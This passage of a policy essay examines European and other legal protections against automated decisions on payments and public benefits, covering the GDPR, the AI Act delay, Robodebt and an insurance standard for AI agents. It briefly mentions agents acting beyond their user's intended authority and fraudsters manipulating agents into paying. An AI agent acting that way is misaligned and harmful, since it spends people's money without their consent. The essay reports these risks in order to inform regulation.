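| Law | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limits on important decisions made solely by automated means | Applies, with amendments proposed |
| AI Act | Human oversight of AI that decides on essential public benefits | Postponed to 2 December 2027, and to August 2030 for many existing public systems |
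| Data Act | A way to stop certain smart contracts | Applies to data-sharing agreements only, and the Commission has proposed removing it |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending an allowance would clearly count. Refusing a single basket of shopping might not, although the person could go without dinner as a result. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law permits it. In the first two cases, the person can still explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

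A ministry would most likely rely on the third. The law that permits the decision must then contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't list human review among the minimum safeguards. Someone whose bank uses an agent may therefore have a clearer European right to human review than someone who depends on a public allowance. National law is the main protection for the allowance recipient, and it often provides appeals.

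The word "solely" leaves another gap. If an official clicks "approve" on each of the agent's proposals, the ministry could claim that a person decided. European data protection authorities say the person must have real influence over the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Approving nearly every proposal within seconds would be poor evidence of human involvement, but the holder would need access to the ministry's records to prove that the official did this.

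The AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The public authority must give them the training and powers they need, though the Act doesn't say how many decisions one person may oversee. An agent that ended food allowances would count as high-risk. An agent that decided at the till whether an allowance could pay for soup is a harder case, because it would change only what the holder could buy, not the allowance itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses has no general entry for banks' agents that block suspicious payments.

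These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A ministry that introduced an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties applied.

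The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments kept August 2026 as the starting date for that right. But the right depends on a classification that doesn't take effect until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet.

The Data Act's smart-contract rule has limited relevance to programmable money. Since September 2025, it has required a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, but only in smart contracts used to carry out data-sharing agreements, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. A contract that releases a car's sensor data to a repair company might be covered. The 200-euro escrow, the food allowance and most DeFi services would not be. The proposed Digital Omnibus amendments would delete the rule, but their text was still subject to negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's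 *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example of what happens when people can't easily contest automated decisions about money. The scheme involved software that did simple arithmetic and debts in ordinary Australian dollars, not an AI agent or programmable money.

From 2016, the government compared benefit recipients' yearly income in tax office records with the fortnightly income they had reported. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence, the software spread the yearly figure evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging assigned them A$1,000 every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000. To disprove the debt, they might have to find payslips from several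 years earlier.

Under the previous system, staff had looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but by early 2017 the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected around A$751 million of it.

People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging a person's income couldn't by itself prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal to a higher level, where a ruling might have set a precedent. The department could therefore lose individual cases and continue averaging everyone else's income. The government didn't concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case.

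A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and it heard from the families of people who had died by suicide. Its recommendations included a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and independent scrutiny of the underlying rules.

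A European system like Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR could still apply, since its rules don't depend on whether a system uses AI.

An agent might have avoided Robodebt's mistake, because it could have noticed that someone worked for only half the year. But anyone could show what was wrong with averaging by using simple arithmetic, and a single published ruling could have invalidated every debt based on it. An agent may have a different reason for each refusal. One holder's successful appeal would then do little to help the next holder, unless the ministry had to search for similar decisions and reconsider them.

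### Spreading the losses

Another approach is to arrange compensation before anything goes wrong. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which would add escrow and underwriting to agents' work. They argue that better training can make failures rarer but can't guarantee a result, so users need a promise about what happens to their money when an agent fails.

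The standard separates an agent's fee from the money it handles. For a translation, only the fee is at risk, so escrow with an evaluator, as in ERC-8183, is enough. If an agent exchanges currency, the user must hand over the money before anyone can check the outcome. An underwriter can then offer cover for a premium, and may require the company behind the agent to post collateral. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars, with a 20-cent premium and one dollar of collateral. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses the user up to the agreed limit.

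Mandates under AP2 or Verifiable Intent would first establish that the agent had permission. The new standard would then govern the financial consequences. Once the user had paid the premium, her assistant agent could release the money with either her approval or the underwriter's, so the underwriter could stand in for the human approver. This is promising because an underwriter that approves carelessly has to pay for the resulting losses.

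The difficulty is pricing the cover. In the paper's model, the premium before any markup is

*q* × (1 − *s*) × *M*,

where *q* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *s* is the share of the money that collateral covers and *M* is the amount. Suppose 1 percent of jobs fail, and the underwriter's screening misses 10 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good jobs. Its estimate comes to 5.85 percent, nearly six times the true rate. For 10,000 euros with 20 percent collateral, the premium would be 468 euros, when the real risk justifies 80. Many users would refuse to pay it. The standard then lets them sign a statement accepting the whole risk, which they may do as carelessly as people approve other prompts.

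Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. They didn't calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, so it can't show what cover would cost in practice. Some of the researchers work for companies that build services for agents, including t54, the start-up that publishes the standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a broader insurance structure for agents, but to price that insurance well, insurers will also need records of how often agents fail.

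Escrow and cover protect the user who commissions a job, but the allowance holder hasn't commissioned anything. A ministry could borrow the idea by paying a fixed sum, say 20 euros, for each refusal that a reviewer overturned. The cost of wrongful refusals would then appear in the ministry's budget.

Official guidance has so far concentrated on firms' internal controls and generally leaves open who must repay a customer. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*. The word "intended" means the warning would cover the down jacket as well as a broken spending limit. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on managing AI risks in financial firms, which also cover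 agents. In Britain, the Mills Review found that payment rules assume a person approves each transaction, according to *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce*, a blog post by the payment company GoCardless.

### Is existing law enough?

People who think existing law is sufficient can point out that it already covers delegation. Customers have long agreed to direct debits in advance, and employers are bound by what their staff buy. Open Banker, a financial policy publication, has published an argument that regulators can extend existing principles of identity, intent and liability to agents. General rules may also last longer than rules written for current products. Robodebt partly supports this view, since it was unlawful without any special law on algorithms.

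Critics can answer that the existing definitions leave gaps, as in the British refund scheme. Klungness and colleagues also note that Regulation E doesn't cover payments made entirely in crypto. Someone whose agent pays a thief in stablecoins may have a good legal claim but no one to bring it against.

For purchases, regulators could close much of the gap with modest changes. They could make a payment eligible for a refund if a fraudster manipulated the agent, just as if the fraudster had deceived its owner. They would have to be more careful about refunds for ordinary misunderstandings. If banks had to refund every purchase that a customer said the agent had misjudged, some customers would blame the agent for things they no longer wanted, and other customers would pay for those refunds through higher fees.

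Restrictions on programmable money call for faster remedies more than new legal principles. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone with no other income can't wait for a hearing afterwards. The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to end a food allowance. It is harder to apply at the till, where a hearing before each refusal would be impossible. For these purchases, a law could instead require the ministry to pay first, up to a cap, and review them later.
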